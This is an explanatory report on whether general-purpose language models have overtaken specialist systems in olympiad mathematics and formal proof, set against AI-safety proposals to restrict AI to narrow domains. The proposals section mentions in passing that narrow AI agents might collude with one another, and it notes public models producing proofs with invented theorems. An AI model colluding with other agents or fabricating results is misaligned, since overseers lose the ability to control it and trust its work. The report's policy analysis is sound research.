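# General-purpose models overtaking specialist systems in mathematics and science

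## The claim about domain restriction and how to test it

A specialist AI system has an architecture, training data and output format chosen for a single task or field. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the positions of its atoms. A general-purpose model is a language model trained on a broad mix of text, code and other data and used for many kinds of task. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Specialist systems used to be the obvious choice for hard technical problems. The choice has been less clear since July 2025, when general-purpose models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where systems built for mathematics had held the best AI result a year earlier.

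This matters for AI policy because several researchers who think very capable general systems are too dangerous to build want society to build narrower or more controllable ones instead. They expect to lose little by doing so. Whether they are right depends partly on how much worse an AI system gets at a subject such as chemistry when its developers restrict it to that subject.

### How the systems learn

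Both kinds of system are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers (the weights) that turn an input into an output. To train one, its makers need a way to score its outputs. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) uses image recognition as an example in *Keep the Future Human*. The network gives a probability to each possible label for a picture, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the right label. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability, and repeats the process a huge number of times.

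A specialist system is scored on one task. A chess program is scored on winning, and AlphaFold on how close its predicted structure is to one that experimenters have measured. A general-purpose model's score looks just as narrow. The model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The model becomes general because of the text it is trained on. If that text includes proofs, court rulings and computer programs, the model has to learn something about all of them to predict it well. Aguirre estimates that the leading models of early 2025 each took 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train.

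Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score may come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. This kind of practice used to be a great strength of specialist systems. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, became superhuman because it could train on games generated from the rules as well as on games by human experts. A general-purpose model can now get similar practice in any field where a computer can check the answers, in addition to what it learned from text.

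Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning first, or make many attempts and compare them. Aguirre gives figures for GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which human experts averaged 70%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did not reason at length before answering, scored 56%, while its o1 and o3 models, which did, scored 78% and 88%. Reasoning at length can take a lot of computation. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations on each question of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that take a competent person ten to a hundred seconds each. The higher estimate is a thousandth of the computation in a 10<sup>25</sup>-operation training run. So when a general-purpose model beats a specialist, it's useful to compare how much computation each used.

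Test results may also reflect memorisation, which means answering from material seen in training instead of working the problem out. Aguirre describes the training text of the big models as a large fraction of all the good text anyone has ever written, so an old exam question may well be in it along with its answer. Specialist systems can memorise too, but their training sets are usually smaller and better documented, which makes overlap with test questions easier to check. The tests least affected by memorisation use questions written after training ended.

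### The claim

This section examines the claim that an AI system confined to one field, or to science as a whole, would lose little capability in that field. If the claim is true, society could get most of the scientific benefit of AI without building fully general systems.

A restriction loses "little" capability if the restricted system does the wanted task almost as well as the best unrestricted system of similar budget. By this measure, a chemistry model loses capability if it misreads a spectrum that a general-purpose model of the same price reads correctly, but not if it can't write a sonnet, since that isn't part of the wanted task.

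The purest version of the idea is STEM AI, described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Evan Hubinger was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use tools for inspecting its internals to make sure it wasn't modelling anything else. This restriction is meant to make the model safer, because one that has never had to model people should be much worse at tricking them.

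Hubinger assesses each proposal on two practical criteria. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure without losing that lead, and performance competitive if the finished system would do the things people want advanced AI for. He thinks the training competitiveness of a science-only system depends a lot on how hard scientific problems turn out to be for machine learning, compared with language or robotics. He is torn about its performance competitiveness. Such a system would be useless for many purposes, including research on making later AI systems safe, but solving problems like protein folding could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI.

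He doesn't ask whether a model trained only on science would be as good at science as one trained on everything. There was little reason to ask in 2020, when language models could not do serious science. The question is relevant now, and both of his practical questions depend on the answer. If the restricted model is nearly as good, a cautious developer gives up little by building it. If it's far behind, every developer has a reason to drop the restriction, and any rule imposing it has to work despite that incentive.

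### What each proposal restricts

The best-known proposals in this area all lean on something like the claim, but none of them simply confines AI to a subject.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single self-improving agent. Each service would be restricted to a bounded task with bounded resources, and one would develop new services. Drexler says this arrangement gives up neither efficiency nor generality, but he is comparing it with the single agent, not with a general-purpose language model.

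Drexler spends a whole chapter arguing that a narrow task doesn't require narrow knowledge, though he also says that tight limits on what a system knows could help keep it safe. His example is machine translation. A translation system only turns one string of text into another, but to do it really well it would need knowledge of sport, law, molecular biology and human motives. He expects a module for translating chemistry textbooks to gain from models trained on mathematics texts, and he thinks the best divisions between modules will be soft ones that developers choose for efficiency. He also reports an early case of a broader model catching up with narrower ones. In 2016 Google trained one network on 12 language pairs, with no more parameters (278 million) than it had used for a single pair, and the result came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. Later multilingual models outperformed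 those earlier single-pair systems. Evidence that one general-purpose model does better than a collection of task-focused parts would therefore be more of a problem for Drexler than evidence that breadth helps with chemistry, which he more or less predicted.

Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he wants governments to keep developers from combining all three. His main instruments are hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, strict liability for developers whose systems combine the three properties, and lighter rules for weaker or more specialised systems. He would still allow what he calls tool AI, which includes AlphaFold but also general models at human level and composites of several models under human oversight.

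He comes closest to stating the claim in *Engineering the future*, the web version of a chapter from his essay Keep The Future Human. There he says that if the world stopped short of superintelligence, "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's benefit. One reason he gives is that systems for recognising speech, playing games or making scientific predictions are already superhuman at their tasks and use far less computation than the caps would allow. Elsewhere in the essay he says that for nearly any well-defined task, developers could probably train a narrow system to beat a human. The claim requires more than that, because a restricted system has to keep up with the best general-purpose models, which have improved a great deal since March 2025.

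Aguirre also concedes that narrow systems may have odd weaknesses because they are narrow, and that cures for diseases will take longer to arrive without AGI. He considers that delay a real loss but thinks it is worth accepting, because the world can build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely, but can't undo a catastrophe. His policy could therefore still be justified if domain restriction sacrificed a fairly large amount of capability, though that would be a bigger sacrifice than the phrase "surprisingly little" suggests.

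Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, would restrict AI according to whether people can control it. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. The definition does not restrict subject matter. It excludes AGI only because nobody yet knows how to control AGI, and a company that could give quantitative safety guarantees, like those regulators ask for with jet engines, could go ahead. His version of the claim is that AGI would at present add little value beyond what tool AI can deliver. A month or so later, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he told a conference in Lisbon that AGI was "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". Whether it is "unnecessary" depends on how much capability people would give up by doing without it. Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025),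 an AI-written summary of a talk he gave the following year, reports that he used the same three properties as Aguirre and classed systems with one or two of them, such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars, as tools.

The Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues restricts agency rather than subject matter, though people sometimes group it with these proposals. One part of the design generates theories that would explain the available observations. The other takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories and weighted by their plausibility. The question can be about anything. The system has no goals of its own and very little freedom of action, since it can only return probabilities. So even if training on everything makes a model better at science, that is not an objection to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues treat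 narrow systems separately, as another way to lower the danger from agents, and warn that narrow agents might still collude with one another.

### Restricting data, outputs or access

A developer can restrict a system to one field by limiting what it learns from, what it may output, or who may use it and for what purposes.

Restricting the training data keeps the other fields out of the model altogether. Drexler's list of ways to constrain AI from outside includes two methods of this type, a focused curriculum and "knowledge metering", which limits the scope of the information a system receives. This is the only one of the three forms that doesn't require anyone to build a general system, so it's the only one that could provide the science without the general AI. It's also the form most likely to weaken the model's performance, because a chemistry model would lose whatever it could have gained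 from mathematics, programming or ordinary prose about how experiments go wrong.

A restriction on outputs does not remove knowledge from the model. The developer trains a broad model and then lets it answer only in the permitted field, or puts it behind an interface that accepts only one kind of request. Hubinger describes a related approach, in which an agent learns to halt when it meets a situation too unlike its training. Inside the field, the model should lose almost no capability, except on borderline questions (is the toxicity of a solvent chemistry or medicine?). But only the restriction prevents users from reaching the model's other abilities.

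Access limits restrict who can use a general system, and they too apply after someone has built it. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on the public release of powerful models, because anyone who has the weights can usually remove the safeguards. He also wants access to depend on risk. Such limits would leave a licensed laboratory with a model's full capabilities but might leave an unlicensed one with none.

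Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to copy a larger one's answers on a chosen task, complicates the test somewhat. Bengio and colleagues list it, alongside training on a limited dataset, as a way to make a narrow system. The resulting system may be narrow, cheap and very good, but its skill comes from a generalist, so its success is not evidence that the generalist was unnecessary.

### Four ways a general-purpose model can win

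A report that a general-purpose model has beaten a specialist can describe several quite different events.

The general-purpose model may have beaten the specialist using only its own reasoning and code it wrote, without calling a specialist system. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the claim, provided that neither memorisation nor an unequal budget explains it. The specialist lost despite having an architecture and training set designed for the task. But the win alone doesn't show that the general model's *breadth* was responsible. Reinforcement learning or a lot of test-time compute may explain most of the win, and a science-only model could in principle have had both.

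Developers sometimes include a field's own data, such as protein sequences, in a general-purpose model's training, so the model learns from much of the same data as a specialist. If it then outperforms the specialist, the broader training evidently didn't prevent it from doing well in the field. Testing whether the breadth helped would require training a second model on the protein sequences alone, at a similar budget, and comparing the two. Without that comparison, the advantage may come entirely from the sequences, which a restricted model could also have been trained on.

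The developers may instead have taken a finished general-purpose model and trained it further on the field's texts or tasks, which makes it a domain-tuned language model. If this model beats a specialist trained from scratch, its general training probably helped, which counts against restricting data. If it also beats the general-purpose model it started from, then further training on one field still helps, and a developer could limit the tuned model's outputs to that field with little loss, which supports restricting outputs.

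In a tool-assisted win, the model runs specialist systems and combines what they produce. A language model that calls AlphaFold, spots a doubtful region in the prediction and checks it with a second program may well improve on AlphaFold alone, but it hasn't made AlphaFold redundant. It has taken over the scientist's work of choosing the tool, noticing bad output and deciding what to try next. Aguirre would leave that work with people, and says that biologists and chemists with powerful tools will make enormous gains. The right test therefore compares the model with a human expert who has the same tools. If the expert does about as well in about the same time, the result doesn't count against the claim. If the model is much better or much faster, a laboratory that has only specialist systems gives up some quality or speed, even when each system is the best of its kind.

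## The International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for secondary-school students that began in 1959. Contestants attempt six problems over two days, with three problems in each four-and-a-half-hour session. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and full marks require a complete written proof. Each problem is worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

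The contest is useful for comparing specialist systems with general-purpose models. Its problems are new each year, which limits memorisation. Google DeepMind also attempted the 2024 problems with two specialist systems and the 2025 problems with a language model, which allows a comparison between the two years within one company.

### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, DeepMind's system for geometry, combines a symbolic deduction engine with a language model. The engine is a program with a fixed list of geometric rules. It starts from the facts in the problem, applies every rule that fits, adds the conclusions to those facts and repeats until it reaches the statement it has to prove or the rules yield nothing new. Any proof it finds is correct, because every step follows a rule. But the engine can only use points that are already in the figure, and many proofs depend on drawing an extra one.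 There are infinitely many possible points, so the language model suggests which one to add.

A textbook theorem shows how the parts work together. Suppose triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. An engine that compares one triangle with another can't make progress, because the figure contains only one. The language model then adds D, the midpoint of BC, and the line AD, which splits the figure into triangles ABD and ACD. The engine starts with AB = AC and gets BD = CD from the definition of a midpoint, and the two triangles share the side AD. Since all three sides match, the angles match too, so the angle at B equals the angle at C. If D hadn't helped, the language model would have added another point, and the engine would have run again on the larger figure.

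AlphaGeometry 2, the version used for the 2024 olympiad, did the same with much harder figures. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes its solution to Problem 4, which is to prove that two particular angles add up to 180° in a figure built from a triangle ABC whose inscribed circle has centre I. One of the angles involves L, the midpoint of AB. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI such that AEB is a right angle. By a standard theorem, E then lies on the circle with diameter AB, so L is equally far from A, B and E. This created the pairs of similar triangles required for the proof, which the system finished 19 seconds after receiving the problem in formal notation.

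AlphaGeometry 2 is a highly specialized system. Its language model used a Gemini architecture, but DeepMind trained it from scratch on about ten times as much synthetic data as it had used for the first AlphaGeometry. Its deduction engine was also about a hundred times faster. It solved 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 53% for the first AlphaGeometry.

### AlphaProof

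AlphaProof worked on everything except geometry. It writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics with a built-in proof checker. A user states a theorem in Lean's notation, for example that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*. Lean displays this as a goal. The user enters a step, and Lean either rejects it or works out what remains to be proved. One step might rewrite *n*² + *n* as *n*(*n* + 1), and the next might split the goal in two, one for even *n* and one for odd *n*. Once no goals remain, the proof is complete and valid. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

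Lean suits reinforcement learning because no wrong proof can earn a reward. A language model that writes its proofs in English may produce steps that look right and aren't. The drawback, as Google DeepMind explains, is that people have written very little mathematics in formal languages, while ordinary mathematical text is orders of magnitude more plentiful. AlphaProof got round this shortage by manufacturing its own exercises. The procedure went as follows:

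1. DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate ordinary problem statements into Lean, and gave it about a million problems. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the press release for the AlphaProof paper in *Nature*, the training set came to 80 million formal statements, which works out at about 80 for each original problem. A bad translation could still be a useful exercise, since it was a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.
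2. AlphaProof searched for proofs with the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. In chess, a neural network proposes moves and estimates how good each position is, and the search looks further along the most promising lines. In AlphaProof the goals that remain are the position and a Lean step is the move.
3. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, the training procedure adjusted the network towards the steps that had led to it. The network could then solve harder problems, which gave it new proofs to learn from. This went on for weeks before the contest.
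4. During the contest AlphaProof also generated variations on the problem it was working on (a special case, say) and ran the training loop on those until it found a full solution to the original.

The last step goes well beyond thinking for longer. It changes the network's weights to suit a single problem.

AlphaProof still relied a good deal on general-purpose AI. A Gemini model produced the problems AlphaProof trained on, and AlphaProof's network began as a pretrained language model. So its results don't show that a developer could have built it from formal mathematics alone.

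### 28 points in 2024

People translated the six 2024 problems into formal notation by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Where a problem asked for a value, AlphaProof had to find it as well as prove it correct. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the proofs under the IMO's rules and gave all four full marks. The total was 28 points, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

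Unlike the contestants, the systems had the problems put into a convenient form for them and had no time limit. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. DeepMind also tried a different kind of system on the same problems, which was built on Gemini and reasoned in ordinary language, and thought the results showed great promise. A year later, DeepMind relied on that approach alone.

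### 35 points in 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Twenty-six of the 630 students who competed scored higher.

OpenAI used an unreleased experimental model. Alexander Wei and Sheryl Hsu, two of the three researchers behind it, described the work in a Scientific American interview, *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). The model worked within the contestants' time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, had no internet access or mathematical software, and wrote its proofs in English. Three former IMO medallists graded them. DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model follows several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them. It worked under the same time limit, also without tools.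 The IMO's own graders marked its proofs, so its score was officially certified, unlike OpenAI's (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026).

Both models failed on Problem 6, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and every column. An obvious arrangement takes 4,048 tiles. The minimum is 2,112, and no language model found it. OpenAI's model gave no answer. Wei considered this a good sign, because language models often make up an answer when they don't have one.

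The successful proofs weren't always elegant. Problem 1 was about covering a triangular array of points with straight lines. A person can see that, in any array above a certain size, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Both models needed paragraphs of algebra to establish this, according to *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of spatial intuition. A general-purpose model can apparently make up for such a weakness by reasoning for longer.

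The models publicly available at the time did much worse. MathArena, a project that tests language models on newly released competitions, ran several of them on the same six problems. Each model made 32 attempts at a problem and picked its best in a knockout tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). A bronze medal required 19. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all scored lower than Gemini, and the proofs contained logical errors, gaps and invented theorems. The project's paper, *MathArena* (2025), reports that the models scored below 40% on this contest.

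Being general-purpose was therefore not enough for a model to reach gold in 2025. The two companies said only a little about what accounted for the difference between 13 points and 35. Some of the difference was procedural. Huang and Yang soon reached gold-medal level with models that were already public by having them check and revise their proofs in a loop. Their method required no further training, so the public models must already have had much of the ability, but they couldn't produce proofs without gaps reliably enough. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as showing that the method doesn't depend on any particular model.

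### How general were the 2025 models?

OpenAI made the stronger claim to generality. Wei wrote that the team had reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute. His colleague Jerry Tworek said that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" and was a general-purpose base model with continued training. The best support for this is Tworek's statement that the same reinforcement learning system had produced both the ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and a model that came second in a programming contest run by the Japanese company AtCoder.

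But OpenAI had prepared the model for olympiad mathematics. Wei belonged to a team called MathGen, and the project began a few months before the contest as what he called a "mad dash" to do well in it. The researchers tracked their progress on an internal test set, and Wei graded some of the results himself. Noam Brown, the third member of the team, wrote at the time that OpenAI had collected, curated and trained on high-quality mathematical data. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports OpenAI's claim that the model had no specific training on IMO tasks. The model must have had practice at writing hard proofs, so the claim probably means that OpenAI built no component solely for olympiads.

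Google disclosed more preparation. According to its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, DeepMind had trained this version of Gemini with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use theorem-proving data. It had also given the model access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added "some general hints and tips" on IMO problems to its instructions. The 2025 Deep Think was therefore close to a domain-tuned language model. It still differed greatly from AlphaProof, since it read the problems in English and had no proof checker.

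People in this dispute used the word "general" in several senses, which have different implications for domain restriction. A model can be called general because it also writes software and answers questions about history, and a training method because it works for subjects other than mathematics. Neither sense implies that the training data contained no olympiad problems. Hsu's account is mostly about the method. Earlier reinforcement learning had worked best on tasks with a single correct answer that a computer could check, and her team had found a way to grade long answers that were harder to judge. This removed AlphaProof's main advantage, because a language model could now be trained effectively on proofs without Lean. But a model restricted to mathematics could presumably be trained the same way.

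Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, called the result impressive and asked how the architecture differed from earlier models, how much each problem had cost, what kind of data the model had been trained on, and whether the ability would carry over to other sciences. OpenAI did not answer these questions at the time. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, by a former grader, argues that outsiders need to see the exact prompts because even a small addition can make a problem much easier. The grader would have considered it cheating if the prompt for Problem 4 had so much as included the number 6.

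These complaints about 2025 were fair, and OpenAI answered only part of them by publishing the proofs. Readers could check that the proofs were correct but not how the model had produced them. A year later, people outside the companies could run the models themselves, which addressed the complaints better.

### The perfect scores of 2026

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai in July. A gold medal required 29 points, and seven of the 666 contestants scored a perfect 42. AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), also scored 42. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam, worked under a time limit, and sent their solutions to the IMO organisers for grading. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention.

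Huawei's entry was built for competitions. A notice on the Chinese news portal 中华网, *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), says that Huawei took part at the IMO's invitation and quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the 42 points. It calls the system a competition agent of Xiaoyi, the assistant that Huawei markets in English as Celia. The trade journalist 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, describes it as an agent optimised for contests, not a general large model. He says it turns the problem into a formal representation, reasons in many steps, goes back to check intermediate results, and calls outside tools for symbolic calculation and for drawing geometric figures. He sees it as part of a wider trend of pairing a general base model with an agent for one field. Huawei's perfect score is therefore partly a success for specialisation, though the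 agent probably relies on a general model.

Xiaohongshu's case is more mixed. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) attributed the score to dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in its family. The company promised to release the model, and released a preview on 14 August. According to dots studio's model card, *dots3-note-prev*, the preview is a broad model with 280 billion parameters that takes in text, images, video and audio, and its developers optimised it for everything from general knowledge to programming.

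The version that took the test, however, differed somewhat from the released model. According to the lab's own explanation, relayed by van Weelie (2026) in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, it was a separate branch of the model placed inside a harness, a program that controls what a model is asked, stores its attempts and feeds the results back to it. This harness generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. So a general-purpose model supplied the reasoning, but Xiaohongshu had built the system around it for this kind of problem. Both companies' models had help in reaching their perfect scores.

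NVIDIA also entered officially and scored 30. Its account is much more useful for judging what olympiad-specific work contributes. Moshkov and colleagues started from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general-purpose model with 550 billion parameters, and made two versions that specialised in proofs. They trained one to imitate 414,890 examples of proofs, corrections and gradings that they had generated with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They trained the other by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that Nemotron could solve in some attempts but not in all.

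The unchanged model and both specialists then worked together on each contest problem, starting with 384 attempted proofs. The two specialists judged every attempt 16 times between them, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks all 16 times. If none passed, up to 16 of the best attempts went back to all three models with the judges' criticisms, and the models wrote 192 revisions. This could continue for up to eight rounds. The system used no proof checker or other tools and had no internet access. It solved four of the problems completely and scored one point on each of the other two, Problems 3 and 6.

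In development tests, Moshkov and colleagues found that a second version of the model could solve problems that the first could not, while doubling the attempts from a single version added little. The extra training on proofs therefore seems to have helped, although a mixture of models might do somewhat better simply because the models make different mistakes.

### General-purpose models on their own

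The strongest unaided result of 2026 comes from Claude Opus 5, a model that people mostly use for programming and office work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company gave the model each of the six problems with an instruction to write a rigorous, self-contained proof, using no harness, no tools, and at most 256,000 tokens per attempt. The model produced four independent solutions to every problem, and a panel of three language models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then graded one solution to each problem, which Anthropic had chosen in advance by its position in the packet, and gave all six full marks.

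The model's training data ended in May 2026, two months before the contest, so it can't have included the solutions. Anthropic didn't pick out the successes either, with one small exception. When an attempt hit the length limit, Anthropic reran it with the model set to reason less, and one of the solutions came from such a rerun.

Others found similar results with models that anyone can pay to use. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, China's Moonshot AI and the mathematics startup Axiom Math, and reported that each scored 42 points. Cline, a company that makes a programming agent, ran eight models through its own software without internet access and had other language models grade the proofs. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) gives the scores below. The scores count the best of several attempts at each problem, but the prices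 cover a single best run.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |
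| Median contestant | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 16 | |

(The contestants' medians for single problems needn't add up to the median total.)

DeepSeek V4 Flash matched the official score of NVIDIA's system without any olympiad training after its release, at least when it could keep the best of several attempts. Single scores deserve some caution, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 got 42 from Das and 35 from Cline. Cline warns that changing the prompt or retrying can shift a result on such a small set of problems.

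How much a harness adds depends on the model inside it. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tests five models both in their makers' own coding agents and in AutoFyn, a harness for long tasks. Its strict marking rule gives seven points for a complete proof and zero if an essential step is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points from AutoFyn, while GLM 5.2, a weaker model, rose from 20.7 to 32.0, enough for gold. But the weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 runs, whichever harness they used. A good harness can help a model use its abilities more reliably, as Huang and Yang's result also suggested, but a sufficiently strong model gains little from one.

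This largely settles the argument about task-specific preparation in the form of harnesses, hints and curated solutions, but the argument about training data is still open. In 2026 a general product given a plain instruction did better than Google's 2025 model, which a sceptic could reasonably say had been coached for the exam. Anthropic says that it trained Claude Opus 5 on public web text, public and private datasets and synthetic data, which could easily include olympiad problems. Human contestants also prepare, sometimes for thousands of hours, so practice is no reason to discount the achievement.

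### Computation and grading

Many mathematicians thought the comparison with students was unfair. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* objects to generating many solutions and submitting the best, which is like letting several students work separately and handing in only the strongest answer. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former gold medallist, argued that students would also do far better if their team leader gave them days per problem, rewrote the questions for them, or quietly withdrew the team whenever it failed. Dolinar said in 2025 that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods or how much computation they had used.

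This objection stands for the 2025 models. Brown said that OpenAI's model thought for hours, but the company didn't publish the cost, and the gold medal may well have taken an enormous amount of computation. NVIDIA's figures from 2026 show how large such a run can be. Its system wrote about 707 million tokens and used 1,464 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to find the six proofs it submitted. The total reached 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 GPU-hours once the rounds already under way had finished.

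The best general-purpose models of 2026 no longer appear to win by using more computation. Claude Opus 5 wrote at most 256,000 tokens for each solution, while NVIDIA's system needed an average of 118 million per problem to reach its submissions, about 460 times as many, although a token doesn't take the same amount of computation in every model. All 24 of Claude's solutions passed, so there was no need to select the best. A few dollars' worth of GPT-5.6 Sol is also little computation compared with three days of AlphaProof retraining itself on variations of a single problem. The comparison with AlphaProof is rough, because DeepMind's announcement of the 2024 result gives no figure for its computation.

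Grading is harder to resolve. In an online discussion a few weeks before the 2025 contest (Myers and Buzzard, 2025), Joseph Myers said he thought that a proper comparison with human scores needed the same mark schemes, which the IMO doesn't publish, and that companies should therefore have arranged for official graders well in advance. Language models are questionable substitutes for those graders. In NVIDIA's run, the system's own judges and a separate jury of models both put the total at about 32 points, but the official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models gave more credit to proofs that officially earned only one point each. The NVIDIA team concluded that model-based graders miss some of the same flaws in proofs.

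Scores like Cline's may therefore be a point or two high. Perfect scores are less affected, because graders use a mark scheme mainly to decide how much an incomplete proof is worth, and a complete proof should get seven points under any scheme. Anthropic's human experts found six complete proofs, and official graders gave both Chinese systems full marks.

### Did general-purpose models overtake the specialists?

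In August 2025, Epoch AI argued that it was too early to say that language models had overtaken AlphaProof. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. He rated the five problems that the language models solved between 5 and 25, which is easy to medium, and the sixth 50. Only two other IMO problems since 2000 had been that hard. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. No problem in the 2025 contest was rated close to 40, so the language models had no chance to show whether they could match that result. Epoch AI thought the advance was mainly in reliability. The models had only one submission per problem and made no logical slips in five long proofs, which no computer could check for them.

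A specialist system did as well as the best general-purpose models in 2025. The startup Harmonic built Aristotle, which writes formal proofs, as AlphaProof does, and it solved the same five problems. Harmonic published *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* (2025) alongside a technical report on the system's design.

The 2026 contest was a better test because the median contestant scored zero on two of its problems, 3 and 6. General-purpose models solved both without help, so Epoch AI's objection no longer applies to them. But it's hard to call the result a defeat for specialist systems, since Axiom Math's system got a perfect 42 in Das's test and Huawei's contest agent got one from the official graders. The olympiad can't show which kind of system is better when both get full marks. DeepMind's specialist systems fell behind in the sense that they are no longer needed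 for this contest, since a general-purpose model can now do the job for a few dollars, working from the English text of the problem.

The specialists keep one clear advantage, because Lean verifies their proofs, while a person has to check a proof written in English. But this difference is now less clear. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a team of agents running on GPT-5.6, a general-purpose model, that solved all six of the 2026 problems in Lean.

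## Formal proof and open problems

Specialist and general-purpose models now perform similarly at the olympiad. Formal proof should suit specialists better, because Lean, the proof language AlphaProof used, gives them a reliable training signal. Several companies have built provers to take advantage of this.

### How a dedicated prover works

Dedicated provers differ mainly in how often they use Lean to check their work. AlphaProof and Harmonic's Aristotle propose one step at a time and search over the possible next steps. Aristotle also drafts lemmas (intermediate results) in ordinary language. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, writes a whole proof at a time. Seed-Prover 1.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, works lemma by lemma and keeps each one that Lean accepts.

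In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, ByteDance's Seed team (2025) describes fine-tuning its previous prover on synthetic examples of how to use Lean, Python, and a search engine for Lean's main library of theorems. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model received a formal statement, sometimes with a proof sketch in English, and scored 1 if Lean accepted its proof and −1 if not. The team left out problems that the model already solved easily and problems that it couldn't solve however they prompted it, since neither would have taught it much. Over roughly a thousand training steps, the model's success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and its tool calls per attempt fell from 15 to about 10.

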